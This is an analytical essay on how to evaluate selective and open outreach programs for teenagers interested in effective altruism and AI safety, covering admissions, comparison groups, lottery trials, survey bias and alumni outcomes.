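Yale's result is weaker evidence against selection than it appears, because of a problem called restriction of range. Suppose a choir admits only singers who score 9 or 10 out of 10 at an audition. Their scores may not help predict who will perform best in concert. The audition could still have kept out people who can't sing in tune, but they never perform in concert, so they can't be compared with the singers who were admitted.

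If applicants' scores and later results follow bell curves, and the program admits strictly by score, the correlation among admitted students is:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here *r* is the correlation between test scores and results among all applicants, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among admitted students divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. For a program that admits the top 11.2 percent, as Leaf did in winter, *u* is about 0.42. A fairly useful test with a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would have a correlation of only 0.24 among those admitted. It would seem to account for about 6 percent of the variation in results, instead of the 25 percent it accounts for among all applicants.

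Restriction of range can explain only part of Yale's results. In each of two spring rounds, the group interviewed 22 people and admitted most of them. If it took the top 15, a correlation of 0.5 would have fallen only to about 0.37, but the group found −0.23 and 0.01. Chance could account for the rest, since there were so few students. In spring 2020, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 0.66, so the interviews could have been useful, useless or misleading. The group reasonably decided that the interviews weren't worth the trouble without some sign that they worked.

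Older applicants with longer records are also hard to judge. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, compared application data with mentors' ratings for 55 to 67 fellows in each of three cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the data accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings, although its summary puts the share below 25 percent. A coding test had little or even negative predictive value. These figures cover only admitted fellows, so restriction of range affects them too. MATS concluded that an application might identify people unlikely to succeed, but ranking those near the top was largely guesswork.

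Non-Trivial accepted 23 students it had initially rejected, because they had done well in Leaf's winter cohort. Some may have improved, but five weeks of coursework also gave the staff far more to judge them on than a puzzle quiz did. Another 20 Leaf graduates joined Non-Trivial without having applied there independently.

Leaf is also well placed to avoid the problem at Yale, because many of its rejected applicants study the same material on their own. It could check, across nearly the full range of puzzle scores, whether those with higher scores are more likely to finish or submit better work. The results would still depend partly on who had enough free time and interest to study without a seminar group.

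LSE's experience suggests using tests that resemble the program, but these take a lot of staff time. To interview all 3,901 winter applicants in groups of five for 75 minutes, Leaf would need about 780 sessions and nearly 1,000 hours of staff time. Using puzzles to choose 800 people to interview would reduce this to 200 hours, but Leaf would miss anyone who was poor at puzzles and excellent in discussion.

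### Selective places and open courses

The practical reason to be selective is that facilitators and mentors have limited time. In 2024, Leaf planned discussion calls of about five students each. Accepting everyone who applied in winter 2026 would have required about nine times as many groups. Yale's organizers had also hoped that selected students would form a closer community and feel more obliged to attend, since someone else had missed out on their place. Selectivity also lets mentors spend more time on exceptional students, if staff can recognize them.

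The results from Yale and MATS cast doubt on that last condition. A program that can reliably identify only the unsuitable applicants will turn away many students who are as promising as those it accepts. Open access avoids this mistake and also helps students whose talents don't show up in a quiz or who have had no chance to build a record of achievement.

Leaf combines the two approaches by inviting applicants it doesn't accept to complete a course as Independent Learners. In winter 2026, 657 of them finished, more than twice the number who earned certificates, and 470 finished in summer. If all of them had been rejected, about 19 percent of rejected applicants finished in winter and 15 percent in summer. Accepted students finished far more often, but they had live seminars and mentors, and Leaf had chosen them partly for traits that might help them persist.

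According to Leaf, about 1,200 of the more than 1,600 people who completed one of its courses in 2024 were Independent Learners. The top 7 percent or so of applicants received the most intensive support as Fellows, and another group received less. In summer 2025, Leaf instead tried offering a further program after the main course to only 1 percent of the original applicants, which let staff choose students for the most expensive support after seeing how they worked.

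An Independent Learner gets the lessons but not the live discussions. For a student who lives far from anyone interested in AI safety, the discussions may matter more than the lessons, which cover ideas that students can increasingly find elsewhere.

Yale's group decided to accept everyone who completed the application, came to the interview, could commit the time and didn't seem clearly opposed to the ideas. If too many people qualified, the group planned to give priority to students about to graduate, who couldn't wait, and to guarantee the others a place in a later round if they reapplied. A program for teenagers would face the same problem with its oldest applicants, since a 19-year-old rejected by Leaf will soon be too old to reapply.

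## Comparison groups and before-and-after studies

Selective programs choose students who would probably do well anyway, so their graduates' later success is weak evidence of what the programs added. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a trial of three summer programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at an elite American technical university. About 64 percent of applicants offered a place in the six-week program earned a STEM degree within six years, as did 52 percent of comparable applicants who received no offer. Crediting the program with every STEM degree in the first group would overstate its effect more than fivefold.

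Evaluators also need a comparison group to tell whether a program changed participants' plans. Future Academy was a six-month program on effective altruism and longtermism for university students and young professionals, with an average age of 24. Afterwards, 92 percent of its fellows said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good. According to Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, 71 percent of rejected applicants who answered said the same. People who apply to such a program are often already reconsidering their careers. Only 14 of the 30 rejected applicants answered, so the gap would have disappeared if three more of those 14 had said yes.

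### Leaf's near-miss comparison

Among risk-focused programs for teenagers, Leaf appears to have made the most careful attempt to measure its effect. Its three-month survey, which led it to set residential programs aside, compared students accepted to its 2023 residential, the Changemakers Fellowship, with applicants who had narrowly missed out. Leaf's director made the comparison with Michael Noetel, who has written about how effective altruism programs could teach better, and they adjusted statistically for differences between the groups.

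This is a near-miss comparison. If a program accepts everyone who scores at least 70, a student with 71 and a student with 69 are probably much alike, and chance may have decided which one got in. Comparing them is far fairer than comparing a student who scored 90 with one who scored 30. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of the remaining differences, but only in traits that were measured. For example, if accepted students were already more interested in AI when they applied, the analysis can compare students who started with the same level of interest.

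The director called the results disappointing, although Leaf found some evidence of positive changes. The director had tried several ways to increase the effect on each student. Some helped a bit, and others made things worse. The director's estimate of cost-effectiveness was about a third of the estimate for the 2022 residential. But Leaf had apparently evaluated the earlier program less strictly, so part of the drop may reflect better measurement rather than a worse program.

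Leaf's public account omits effect sizes and the number of students who answered the survey. The director offered to share a more detailed 50-page document on request. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the program changed few students' plans or the study was too small to detect the changes.

A small study can miss a worthwhile effect. Suppose 40 students in each group answered, and 30 percent of the rejected applicants had changed their career plans. The study would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if about 60 percent of the accepted students had changed theirs. Many organizers would be pleased with 45 percent, but if that were the true figure, the study would fail to find a statistically significant difference about seven times in ten.

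Three months is also a short time. Most of Leaf's students were 16 or 17, so the survey could record what they planned to study but not what jobs they took. Some students will drop their plans after three months, while a student who did nothing in that time might join an AI safety group at university two years later because the name was familiar.

Rejected applicants may join a similar program, which makes the original program look less useful. If a fifth of Leaf's comparison group had found an equally good substitute, the study would have understated the residential's effect by a fifth. The director later concluded that Leaf's online programs or Non-Trivial's fellowship had already identified some of the most promising Changemakers, who had gained about as much from those programs as from the residential.

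Other weaknesses would make the program look better than it was. The accepted students may have been more motivated in ways the application didn't record, and rejection could have made the others less interested in the subject. Students who had just enjoyed a residential may also have felt they owed Leaf a positive answer. Because these biases favor the program, they make the disappointing result more convincing, though it concerns only one cohort.

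Leaf then moved to a format it had tested less rigorously. Participants in its online history course in late 2023 reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the Changemakers had, and reported a larger increase in their interest in effective altruism. Since the course cost much less, Leaf had good reason to prefer it. But the director apparently had no group of rejected applicants to compare these students with, so the course may have had as little effect as the residential.

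### Earlier trials in schools

Catherine Low compiled a list of school outreach projects up to 2019. The students were aged 13 to 18, with a few younger. Low was a teacher before she managed SHIC, which ran three of the projects in the table.

| Project | What students received | Reach | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Better Days, Australia | A talk on global poverty, up to 40 minutes long | 35,000 people, about 70 percent of them in high school | Two listeners changed substantially, both at university |
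| SHIC coordinators | School groups that university students were to set up | 11 coordinators | No school groups |
| SHIC student leaders | A course that students ran for their peers | Perhaps 328 starters and 84 finishers | A few became deeply involved, some of them already interested |
| SHIC instructors | A 90-minute workshop, or four hours over three visits | 2,580 participants in 2018 | Five students came to the first advanced workshop |
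| Splash and Sprout at Yale | One to three 50-minute classes | About 70 students | Positive surveys, but no follow-up |
| Sympathetic teachers | Lessons, courses and clubs in their own schools | At least 530 students | A handful took significant steps or seemed likely to |

SHIC's instructors collected the most data. They surveyed students before and after the workshops and found them much more likely afterward to choose a charity SHIC considered effective. About three months later, SHIC emailed the 662 students whose addresses it had, and 58 started the survey. Only 17 named a charity they would like to support, and six of those 17 (35 percent) chose one that met SHIC's standard, compared with 0.3 percent before the workshops. But those six were only 0.9 percent of the students emailed, and students who remembered the workshop fondly were probably more likely to reply.

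SHIC used invitations to advanced workshops to test whether students would give up any of their time. In the survey right after the first workshop, 18 percent had expressed interest in continuing. SHIC invited 392 students, of whom 17 said they were interested, five came in November, and two of those five returned in December. SHIC cared most about these numbers because it had chosen continued involvement as its main measure of success.

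In Run to Better Days, student volunteers ran a relay of about 1,000 kilometers, stopping to speak at schools and community groups. The run clearly influenced two listeners, including Peter McIntyre, who later founded Non-Trivial. McIntyre thought he probably wouldn't have made a major career change without it. But he was already at university, had read Peter Singer's book on giving and was donating about 30 percent of his income, so he was hardly typical of the audience. In 2015, the organizers also tried to stay in touch with a few interested students at each of ten high schools, but they gave up because engagement was low and they were disorganized.

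The most encouraging results came from a longer course with a familiar teacher. Low taught three 16-hour courses to a total of 41 senior students at a girls' school in New Zealand. Two students remained visibly interested, and Low believed neither would probably have become involved without the course. One of them switched from medicine to microbiology, intending to work on global public health risks. Low came to think that this success depended on knowing the students and being available after the course, which a visiting instructor couldn't do.

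None of these projects seems to have followed a comparison group. This matters less when results are poor, because if almost nobody acts after a workshop, the workshop can't have caused many people to act in that period. SHIC's co-founder Baxter Bullock objected that the most important effects might appear only years later, when a former student chooses a degree or decides what to do with an inheritance. That is possible, but SHIC would have struggled to find out, since over 90 percent of the students it emailed had stopped responding within three months.

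Supporters of selective programs point out that SHIC's workshops are weak evidence about Leaf because they reached ordinary classes. This objection is weaker for the projects whose students chose to attend. Before he ran Leaf, Jamie Harris started an optional club at a college of about 2,400 students near London. Attendance fell from about 20 to 10 in the first year, and no student accepted his offers to discuss their career plans.

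The club was optional but, unlike Leaf, not selective. The Changemakers Fellowship is a better test because Leaf chose the fellows from a large pool and gave them an intensive program. The fellowship's disappointing follow-up results suggest that choosing promising students and spending longer with them may not be enough to change what they do.

### Before-and-after tests of AI education

Evaluations of AI camps seldom measure students' knowledge of ethics or safety both before and after. For example, *High School Summer Camps Help Democratize Coding, Data Science, and Deep Learning* (2024) reports that a quarter of students surveyed at the end were intrigued by the ethical implications of AI. Without an earlier survey, the organizers couldn't tell how many had arrived with that interest.

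*Investigating Girls' Perspectives and Knowledge Gaps on Ethics and Fairness* (2023) describes a workshop on fairness in AI for 32 middle school girls at five computing camps. The researchers added a preliminary survey for the last two groups, but only three of those 17 girls answered any of it. They also had about 14 hours of video and interviews, which are useful for learning how girls reason about fairness but not for measuring how much they learned from the workshop.

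A larger study, *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), covered a one-day workshop in schools rather than a camp. The researchers surveyed students aged 12 to 17 at three government schools and analyzed 205 responses from before the workshop and 163 from after it. On most questions, students rated their own knowledge, confidence or attitudes on a five-point scale. The table gives several results; an effect size of about 0.1 is small and one of 0.3 is medium.

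| Students' own rating | Effect size (*r*) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | 0.445 |
| Understanding of how AI systems learn from data | 0.399 |
| Understanding of bias and errors | 0.302 |
| Privacy skills on social media | 0.245 |
| Interest in a career in AI | 0.189 |
| Belief that AI will affect society positively | 0.094 (not significant) |

Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen response from the later survey would have a higher rating for knowledge of AI than one from the earlier survey about 75 percent of the time, counting ties as half. For interest in an AI career, the figure would be about 60 percent. Both figures would be 50 percent if the ratings had not changed.

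Students may feel more knowledgeable without having learned much, but one question, about which tools use AI, came closer to testing their knowledge. The share who chose Netflix rose from 38.5 to 65.6 percent, and the share who chose Spotify from 60.5 to 76.7 percent. The shares who chose a calculator or a microwave barely changed, but would have risen too if students had simply learned to answer "AI" to everything.

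The researchers collected the surveys anonymously on paper, so they couldn't match each student's two answers. Thirty-five students didn't hand in the second survey. If they were the least interested, the average rating would have risen without anyone learning anything. The schools' schedules also differed, and some students had a lesson on careers instead of the two on safety and misinformation. "Safety" mostly meant deepfakes and personal data, so the study didn't measure how well teenagers understand the danger of losing control of AI.

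Adults' ratings of their own understanding can rise in the same way. *We Are AI* (2025) describes a course on responsible AI for people without technical training. Participants' average rating of their understanding rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in one group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in another. Only 30 people across the two groups completed both surveys.

A before-and-after gain is most convincing when students would be unlikely to improve without the program. *QCaMP* (2025) reports that the average score on a knowledge test rose from 19 to 84 percent during a four-week camp in quantum computing and related subjects. Few teenagers would have learned that much quantum science in a month at home, and wanting to please their teachers wouldn't have helped them get the answers right, so a comparison group would probably have changed the conclusion very little. An AI course could use a similar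 test by describing an unfamiliar system and asking students to explain how it might score well without doing its job.

Attitudes can change for many other reasons. Suppose the share of students who consider AI dangerous rises from 40 to 60 percent during a camp, but an AI accident is in the news that month. If the share among similar students at home rises from 40 to 50 percent, the camp's effect is the difference between the two changes:

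(60 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 10 percentage points

Without the comparison group of students at home, the organizers would have credited the camp with the full 20 points. They would still need to check whether students answered sincerely, since both groups might exaggerate and the students at the camp have more reason to.

### A lottery for borderline applicants

A randomized trial would remove most of the doubt about whether the two groups were alike, but organizers often resist one because they want to give places to the best applicants. Staff at the university that Cohodes and colleagues studied had this concern. The researchers explain the compromise in *Investing in students early*, an interview published by J-PAL, a network that promotes randomized trials. The university ranked the applicants, divided them into groups by rank, and held a lottery within each group.

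In most years, a lottery gave everyone in the top group an offer from a six-week residential program, a one-week residential program or a six-month online program. Those in the lower group received either an offer from the online program or no offer. Even the lower group had strong records, since selectors admitted only 600 to 750 of more than 2,000 applicants to the lottery each year.

The trial shows that a summer program can affect able students years later, and that the format may matter. Cohodes and colleagues estimated that both residential programs raised the share earning STEM degrees from 52 to 64 percent. The online program raised it only to 55 percent, and that increase could easily be due to chance, but the program did increase the share earning degrees from elite universities. The researchers thought the programs worked mainly by encouraging students to apply to more selective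 universities. Leaf's and Non-Trivial's students may have less to gain in this way, because so many would apply to those universities anyway.

Leaf could run a similar lottery. It accepts about 450 students per cohort, so it could admit the best 300 outright and draw lots for the other 150 places among the next 300 applicants. Application scores are probably a poor guide to which of those 300 would benefit most, so Leaf would lose little by choosing at random. A year later, researchers could compare how many of the lottery's winners and losers had taken a further step, such as completing another AI safety course or joining a research program.

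The number of students needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* is the share of students without a place who take the step, and *q* is the share of students with a place who do. The number 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between *p* and *q*, with a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when none exists.

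| Without a place | With a place | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 6% | 10% | 720 |

A rise from 20 to 30 percent seems a reasonable target, since it is slightly smaller than the residential STEM programs' effect on degrees. Two of Leaf's cohorts would supply enough students to detect it. The last row uses the earlier hypothetical example, in which ten of 100 graduates entered AI safety and six would have done so anyway. Detecting that difference in careers would take about 1,440 students and many years.

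In practice, the trial would have to be larger. The researchers would need to count everyone who won a place, including those who never enrolled, because dropping them would make the winners look more committed than the losers. If 84 percent enrolled, as in Leaf's winter 2026 cohort, a 10-point effect on participants would shrink to 8.4 points across all the winners. The trial would then need about 400 students in each group, or 500 if a fifth didn't answer the survey. Leaf could find that many in four cohorts.

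Leaf's effect could also be much smaller. Researchers would need more than 4,300 students in each group to detect a rise from 52 to 55 percent, the size of the online STEM program's estimated effect. Leaf has about 900 places a year across its winter and summer cohorts, so it would have to fill every place by lottery for nearly five years to admit that many students.

Another problem is that rejected applicants can take Leaf's courses as Independent Learners. If applicants who lost the lottery kept this option, the trial would measure only what seminars and mentors add. Leaf might accept that, since those are the parts it has to ration. To measure the effect of the whole course, it could ask these applicants to wait and offer them places in a later cohort. The Brilliant Club, a British education charity, did this in a trial of its Scholars Programme, where the control group took part after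 the evaluation. The promise of a later place makes a lottery easier to accept, but the comparison ends once the second group starts the course.

Researchers would also have to persuade applicants who were not offered a place to answer surveys. In the first long survey of the STEM trial, 85 to 90 percent of students with offers responded, compared with 65 percent of the control group, even though everyone who took part received a gift card. Cohodes and colleagues therefore took their main results from university records, which covered almost all applicants. Leaf planned to start tracking its alumni's university choices and careers in 2026. It could track rejected applicants in the same way if it asked for permission on the application form.

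A lottery among applicants near the cutoff can't measure the program's effect on its strongest students, who matter most if a few exceptional people produce most of the benefit. Leaf and Non-Trivial could copy the STEM trial's other lottery by randomly assigning top applicants who qualify for both programs to one or the other. All of these applicants would get a place, and the organizations would learn which program has the greater effect. But they would have to turn away some of their best applicants to learn whether either program is better than no program.

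## Surveys: what participants report

Much of what Leaf and Non-Trivial publish about their effects comes from surveys of their own students, which are far cheaper to run than a lottery. The students who answer are enthusiastic. Most say the program changed their views on the world's problems, but the evidence that it changed their plans is weaker.

### Satisfaction and confidence

The table gives average scores out of 10. The organizations publish how many students finished each program, but not how many answered these questions.

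| Students | Would recommend | Good use of time | Satisfaction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Trivial fellows, 2023 | 8.5 | 8.6 | – | 161 |
| Non-Trivial fellows, 2024 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 132 |
| Non-Trivial Research Foundations, 2026 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 417 |
| Non-Trivial fellows, 2026 | 9.2 | 9.0 | – | 125 |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | 8.6 | – | – | 320 |
| Leaf, summer 2026 | 8.7 | – | – | 364 |

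Non-Trivial and Leaf say the Research Foundations scores were flat from 2025 to 2026, although the completion rate rose by seven percentage points. Some of the extra finishers were probably less keen students who would have dropped out a year earlier, so the program may have improved slightly despite the flat scores. Each year's scores also leave out the students who dropped out. If the 115 accepted students who didn't finish in 2026 had given an average score of 5 for recommending the program, the average for everyone accepted would have been about 8.0 instead of 8.8.

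Non-Trivial also reports a net promoter score of +75.6 for its 2026 fellows. This is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend the program, minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. So at least three quarters of those who responded answered 9 or 10, and at most about 12 percent answered 6 or less.

Scores like these help staff improve a program. After Non-Trivial rewrote three worksheets in 2024 to help fellows choose projects, the average rating of the worksheets' usefulness rose from 6.8 to 7.8. Fellows rated the speaker sessions and the Discord community at 8.1, so it still made sense to try to improve the worksheets further.

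Overall scores may be less sensitive to quality. In early 2024, Leaf put much less effort into its AI curriculum than into its other courses, yet fellows gave high recommendation scores across all the courses, averaging 9.0. The director took this as a sign that Leaf could add courses quickly. It could also mean that students would give a 9 to almost any free course with friendly mentors and clever classmates. Leaf also noted that its scores were similar to those of Non-Trivial and EA Global, the effective altruism conference series. But recommendation scores don't measure how a program affects participants, and a weekend conference probably affects them quite differently from an eight-week research project.

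Non-Trivial asked its 2024 fellows more specific questions. On average, they rated the program 9.2 for helping them engage with the question of how they could make a difference, 9.2 for giving them confidence that they could, and 9.0 for helping them take action. The last rating is hard to interpret because every fellow had just spent eight weeks on a project and could truthfully give a 10 for that alone, even if they did nothing further.

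Confidence also differs from competence. One of Non-Trivial's aims for 2025 was to raise the share of projects scoring above 8 out of 10 at Demo Day from 18 to 30 percent, so most fellows had left with high confidence but a project below the program's top standard. They may still have learned a great deal from the project, but the confidence question didn't measure that.

Fellows gave lower ratings when Non-Trivial asked whether they expected to stay in touch with friends from the program, averaging 6.3 in 2023 and 7.5 in 2024. The increase could matter because students who keep in touch with other fellows are more likely to hear about further opportunities.

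### Changed views and changed plans

After the winter 2026 cohort, Leaf reported that 82.5 percent of students said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted. Students' average rating for "career plans changed" was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 4.7 in the previous cohort, and nearly half answered above 5.

One figure counts students and the other averages how much they changed, so the two aren't directly comparable. A student who answered 3 had presumably changed their plans a little, and Leaf may have counted equally small changes of view in the 82.5 percent. The closest comparison is between the 82.5 percent and the nearly half who answered above 5, and it suggests that views change more easily than plans, as most people would expect. Deciding that pandemics deserve more attention is much easier than giving up a place to study law.

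The average also doesn't show how the changes were distributed. Two very different cohorts of 100 students could each have an average of 5.1 and 45 students above 5. In the first, 45 students answer 6, 20 answer 5 and 35 answer 4, so everyone has reconsidered their plans somewhat. In the second, 45 answer 10, five answer 2 and 50 answer 1, so nearly half have changed their plans completely and the rest have hardly changed theirs. Leaf could show which cohort its own resembles by publishing how many students gave each answer.

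For a program meant to bring people into AI safety, students' plans matter more than their views, and the direction of a change matters as well as its size. A student who switches from AI safety to biosecurity would report a large change, while one who already hoped to work on AI safety and is now determined to might report none. To learn whether it is sending people into AI safety, Leaf would have to ask students before and after the course how likely they are to work in the field. Winter students mentioned discovering AI safety careers they hadn't known existed, but also mentioned biosecurity, policy and animal welfare.

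A teacher would look for evidence that students understood the material. A student who studies the argument for AI risk, identifies the step they find weakest and still plans to become a doctor has learned as much as a classmate who is convinced. A changed view is slightly better evidence of learning than a changed plan because it suggests that the student thought about the material, but it is good evidence only if the student can explain the change.

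Some of the rise from 4.7 to 5.1 may have come from a change in who enrolled. Leaf's head of courses noticed that fewer winter students had arrived committed to one degree path and thought this probably made them more receptive. Teenagers also change their plans without taking a course. When Leaf compared accepted applicants with those it had narrowly rejected, the difference was smaller than its staff had hoped.

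### The students who don't answer

In 2024, Non-Trivial contacted 454 people for its impact survey, including 176 fellows from 2022 and 2023 and 278 finalists from 2024. It received 164 answers, a response rate of 36 percent, so answers from the people who didn't reply could have changed the results considerably.

If a hypothetical 80 percent of those who answered said the program had benefited them, that would be about 131 people. The share of the whole group who benefited would then be 29 percent (131 of 454) if none of the other 290 had benefited, and 93 percent (421 of 454) if all of them had.

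If *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of respondents who report a benefit, the true share lies between *r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these limits is 1 − *r*, which is 64 percentage points here. If more of the same 164 respondents had reported a benefit, both limits would be higher, but the gap would be the same.

| Assumed share of non-respondents who benefited | Share of all 454 |
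|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 93% |

The extremes are unlikely, since some non-respondents were probably just busy with exams. But people who enjoyed a program are usually more willing to answer its emails, so the 80 percent in this example would probably be too high for the whole group.

Fellows may also have answered more often than finalists, who had done a shorter program. If 100 of the 164 answers came from fellows, the response rate would be 57 percent among fellows and 23 percent among finalists. The combined result would then mostly describe the smaller and more involved group. Non-Trivial could avoid this by reporting the two groups separately.

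Phoning a few non-respondents would help more than sending another mass email. Suppose Non-Trivial chose 30 of the 290 non-respondents at random, reached all of them, and found that 15 had benefited. Its best estimate for respondents and non-respondents together would be 61 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 49 to 72 percent, about a third as wide as the range from 29 to 93 percent. In practice, some of the 30 wouldn't answer, and those who did might be too polite to say the program hadn't helped them.

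Non-response is less of a problem when the aim is to find individual successes. Non-Trivial learned through this survey that some alumni had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and co-authored a report for the United Nations.

### Reasons to give a good answer

Students have practical reasons to please the people who run these surveys. In 2026, Non-Trivial awarded fellows $21,000 in project grants and $42,000 in scholarships, and offered another $7,000 in special prizes. Together, the two organizations referred alumni to other organizations more than 1,500 times. A student who hopes for a grant or a referral may hesitate to criticize the program, even if the staff would not hold it against them.

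Ratings can be inflated even if few students lie. A student torn between a 7 and a 9 may choose the 9 because they liked their mentor. Non-Trivial has a separate anonymous form, so students probably put their names on the feedback form or expect staff to know who wrote it.

Leaf or Non-Trivial could measure how much students answer to please the staff by having a randomly chosen half of a cohort take an anonymous survey collected by an outside researcher. If 82 percent of the students who gave their names reported a change of view and only 70 percent of the anonymous students did, the 12-point difference would be a fair estimate of this effect. The researcher could give each student a private code to match answers from before and after the course without telling the staff who wrote them.

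Paying participants to take the survey would bring in more replies, but their answers could be more favorable if the organizers paid them. An outside researcher could pay everyone the same amount and tell them that staff would see only totals.

### Learning or conformity

Even sincere answers don't show why a student's view changed. Leaf asked students before and after its summer 2025 course how much priority they would give to 13 causes. The average for risks from AI rose from 3.29 to 3.61, and the average for preventing pandemics rose from 2.97 to 3.53. Human rights fell from 4.14 to 3.92, and poverty and health in poorer countries fell from 3.95 to 3.77. Only 119 of the 367 students Leaf reports in the cohort completed the later survey, and their answers varied widely.

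On average, these students moved toward the priorities common in effective altruism. This may be because of what they learned. Few schools spend much time on pandemic prevention, so a student who had never thought about it could have good reasons to rate it higher after a course. Or the students may have noticed which causes their mentors cared about. The ratings would be the same in either case. The average student still gave human rights a higher priority than AI after the course, so Leaf hadn't simply replaced the students' priorities with its own.

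Students' answers to another question hardly changed. Before and after the course, they strongly agreed that when the stakes are high, people should do what is most effective even if they emotionally prefer something else. The average was already about 6 out of 7 at the start, so that belief can't be attributed to the course.

In 2024, Non-Trivial reviewed whether participants were forming their own views, particularly about ideas associated with effective altruism. It then added more criticism of effective altruism to the curriculum, held events and online discussions about that criticism, and changed its prize rubric to favor no particular cause. For 2025, it planned to measure progress partly by whether students agreed that "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research." This question would detect obvious pressure but miss a student who had absorbed the organizers' priorities and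 felt entirely free to choose one of them.

Better questions would ask students to show their reasoning.

| Question | Answer that suggests learning | Answer that suggests conformity |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best objection to the view the course taught? | An objection that a critic would recognize as their own | A weak objection that is easy to dismiss |
| Which step of the argument are you least sure of? | A particular step, with a reason | None, or "the experts know better" |
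| What would make you change your mind? | Evidence that could realistically turn up | Nothing, or only proof that AI is safe |
| What did the course get wrong? | A specific claim, with a reason | Only complaints about the schedule |

For example, a student who has come to see extinction from AI as a serious risk might write that some people think it is science fiction. That answer shows little understanding of why anyone disagrees. A better answer, which the student could give while still being worried, is that specification gaming alone doesn't show that a system could defeat the people trying to stop it.

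Leaf could easily ask students for objections, since it has already done so on its application form. Harris once offered to write up teenagers' objections to videos about effective altruism and longtermism, ideas that were new to many of them. If Leaf asked the same question again after the course, outside graders could compare the two sets of answers without knowing which came first. Students would need to answer live, because a chatbot could otherwise write an excellent objection for them. The graders should also ask for an objection to an argument the course hadn't covered, since students can memorize stock criticisms as easily as stock arguments.

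Trusting experts is often sensible, so a student who defers to them hasn't necessarily failed to think. A student who writes "I can't judge the technical argument, but many researchers are worried" understands the limits of their own knowledge, unlike one who has adopted a mentor's view without noticing.

To detect this kind of influence, Leaf could assign students to seminar groups at random and ask the group leaders for their own ratings before the course starts. Since all the groups study the same material, if students whose leader is most worried about AI consistently become more worried than the others, they are probably responding to the leader as well as to the arguments. A leader who is more worried might also explain the arguments better, so Leaf would need to look at the students' objections as well as their ratings.

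A student can also understand a view well and reject it. One Leaf graduate told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the effective altruist approach was "far too numerical" and lacked the empathy needed to solve the world's problems. That graduate could have truthfully reported a shift in views in Leaf's survey, and would have been counted in the same percentage as a student who came to agree with the approach.

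## Alumni records: how many go on to work in AI safety

In September 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial reported that they knew of more than 40 former students who had held a named position at an organization in effective altruism or AI safety. They had also mapped what more than 500 recent alumni did next. Some of these alumni had done research at MATS or at SPAR, a program of mentored AI safety projects, and others were leading university groups. These figures don't establish the share of students who go on to work in AI safety, which could be much lower than 8 percent (40 out of 500) or, once today's students are older, higher.

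### Why 40 out of 500 is not a success rate

Leaf and Non-Trivial offer more data on request, but they didn't explain in their announcement how they chose the 500. Based on the graduate numbers they have published, at least 2,000 students have finished their main programs, so they have mapped roughly a quarter at most. The easiest alumni to map are those who still chat on Discord, ask staff for references or appear on an AI safety organization's website. If hardly anyone outside the mapped group has found a position, the share among all graduates is closer to 2 percent. The organizations also listed the two figures separately, so some of the 40 may not be among the 500.

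The definition of a position covers any "named staff, organizer, or Fellow affiliation", so a full-time researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, counts the same as a student who helps run the effective altruism group at Warwick. At least five of the 15 named organizations that are not university groups work mainly on something other than AI. SecureBio and Blueprint Biosecurity work on pandemics, ALLFED on feeding people after a catastrophe, Giving What We Can on donations, and Effective Thesis on students' research topics. The number of alumni who earn a living in AI safety must therefore be smaller than the headline figure, perhaps much smaller.

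Most alumni have not had a chance to start a career. Someone who joined Non-Trivial's first fellowship at 17 is about 21 now, and many of this year's alumni are still at school. Suppose that of 500 alumni, 200 are at school, 270 are at university and 30 have finished their degrees. If six of those 30 work in AI safety, that is 20 percent of the people who could have started a career, but only 1.2 percent of all alumni. Because the group of 30 is so small, two more or two fewer people working in AI safety would change the 20 percent to 27 or 13 percent.

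A fairer count would track everyone in a single cohort. Each year, the organizers could publish how many members were at school, at university, working in AI safety, working elsewhere or impossible to find. Non-Trivial's first fellows would be a good choice, since they will be between 22 and 28 in 2030.

A list of positions also leaves out people who try to enter the field and don't get in. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for* is by a Non-Trivial graduate who had expected to move on to the next stage fairly easily because the fellowship was so selective. Instead, the graduate spent six months "floundering" and applying unsuccessfully to one fellowship after another. After later interviewing people in the field about how it recruits, the graduate concluded that its training programs favor researchers over people suited to policy, advocacy or management. A count of positions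 would have recorded nothing for those six months, although the graduate had plainly stayed interested in AI safety.

### Referrals

Leaf and Non-Trivial say they referred individual alumni to openings at other organizations more than 1,500 times in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A referral can help a student who has never heard of a fellowship or who doubts that they are good enough to apply. One student may receive several referrals, so the number of students referred could be far lower.

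Most applications to these openings probably fail. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for* puts acceptance rates below 5 percent at research fellowships and at no more than 2 percent at the three full-time fellowships for non-researchers that the author knew of. If half of the 1,500 referrals led to an application and 5 percent of those applications succeeded, alumni would gain about 38 places. The success rate could be higher, because staff who know both the student and the organization can avoid hopeless matches. But some of the successful students would have applied without a referral.

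The best-documented referrals are those of the 43 Leaf graduates who went on to Non-Trivial's Research Foundations, including the students Non-Trivial had previously turned down. They received more training, but from Leaf's partner rather than an outside program. To show that referrals bring people into AI safety, the organizations would need to report how many alumni applied to outside programs, got in and were still working in the field a year or two later.

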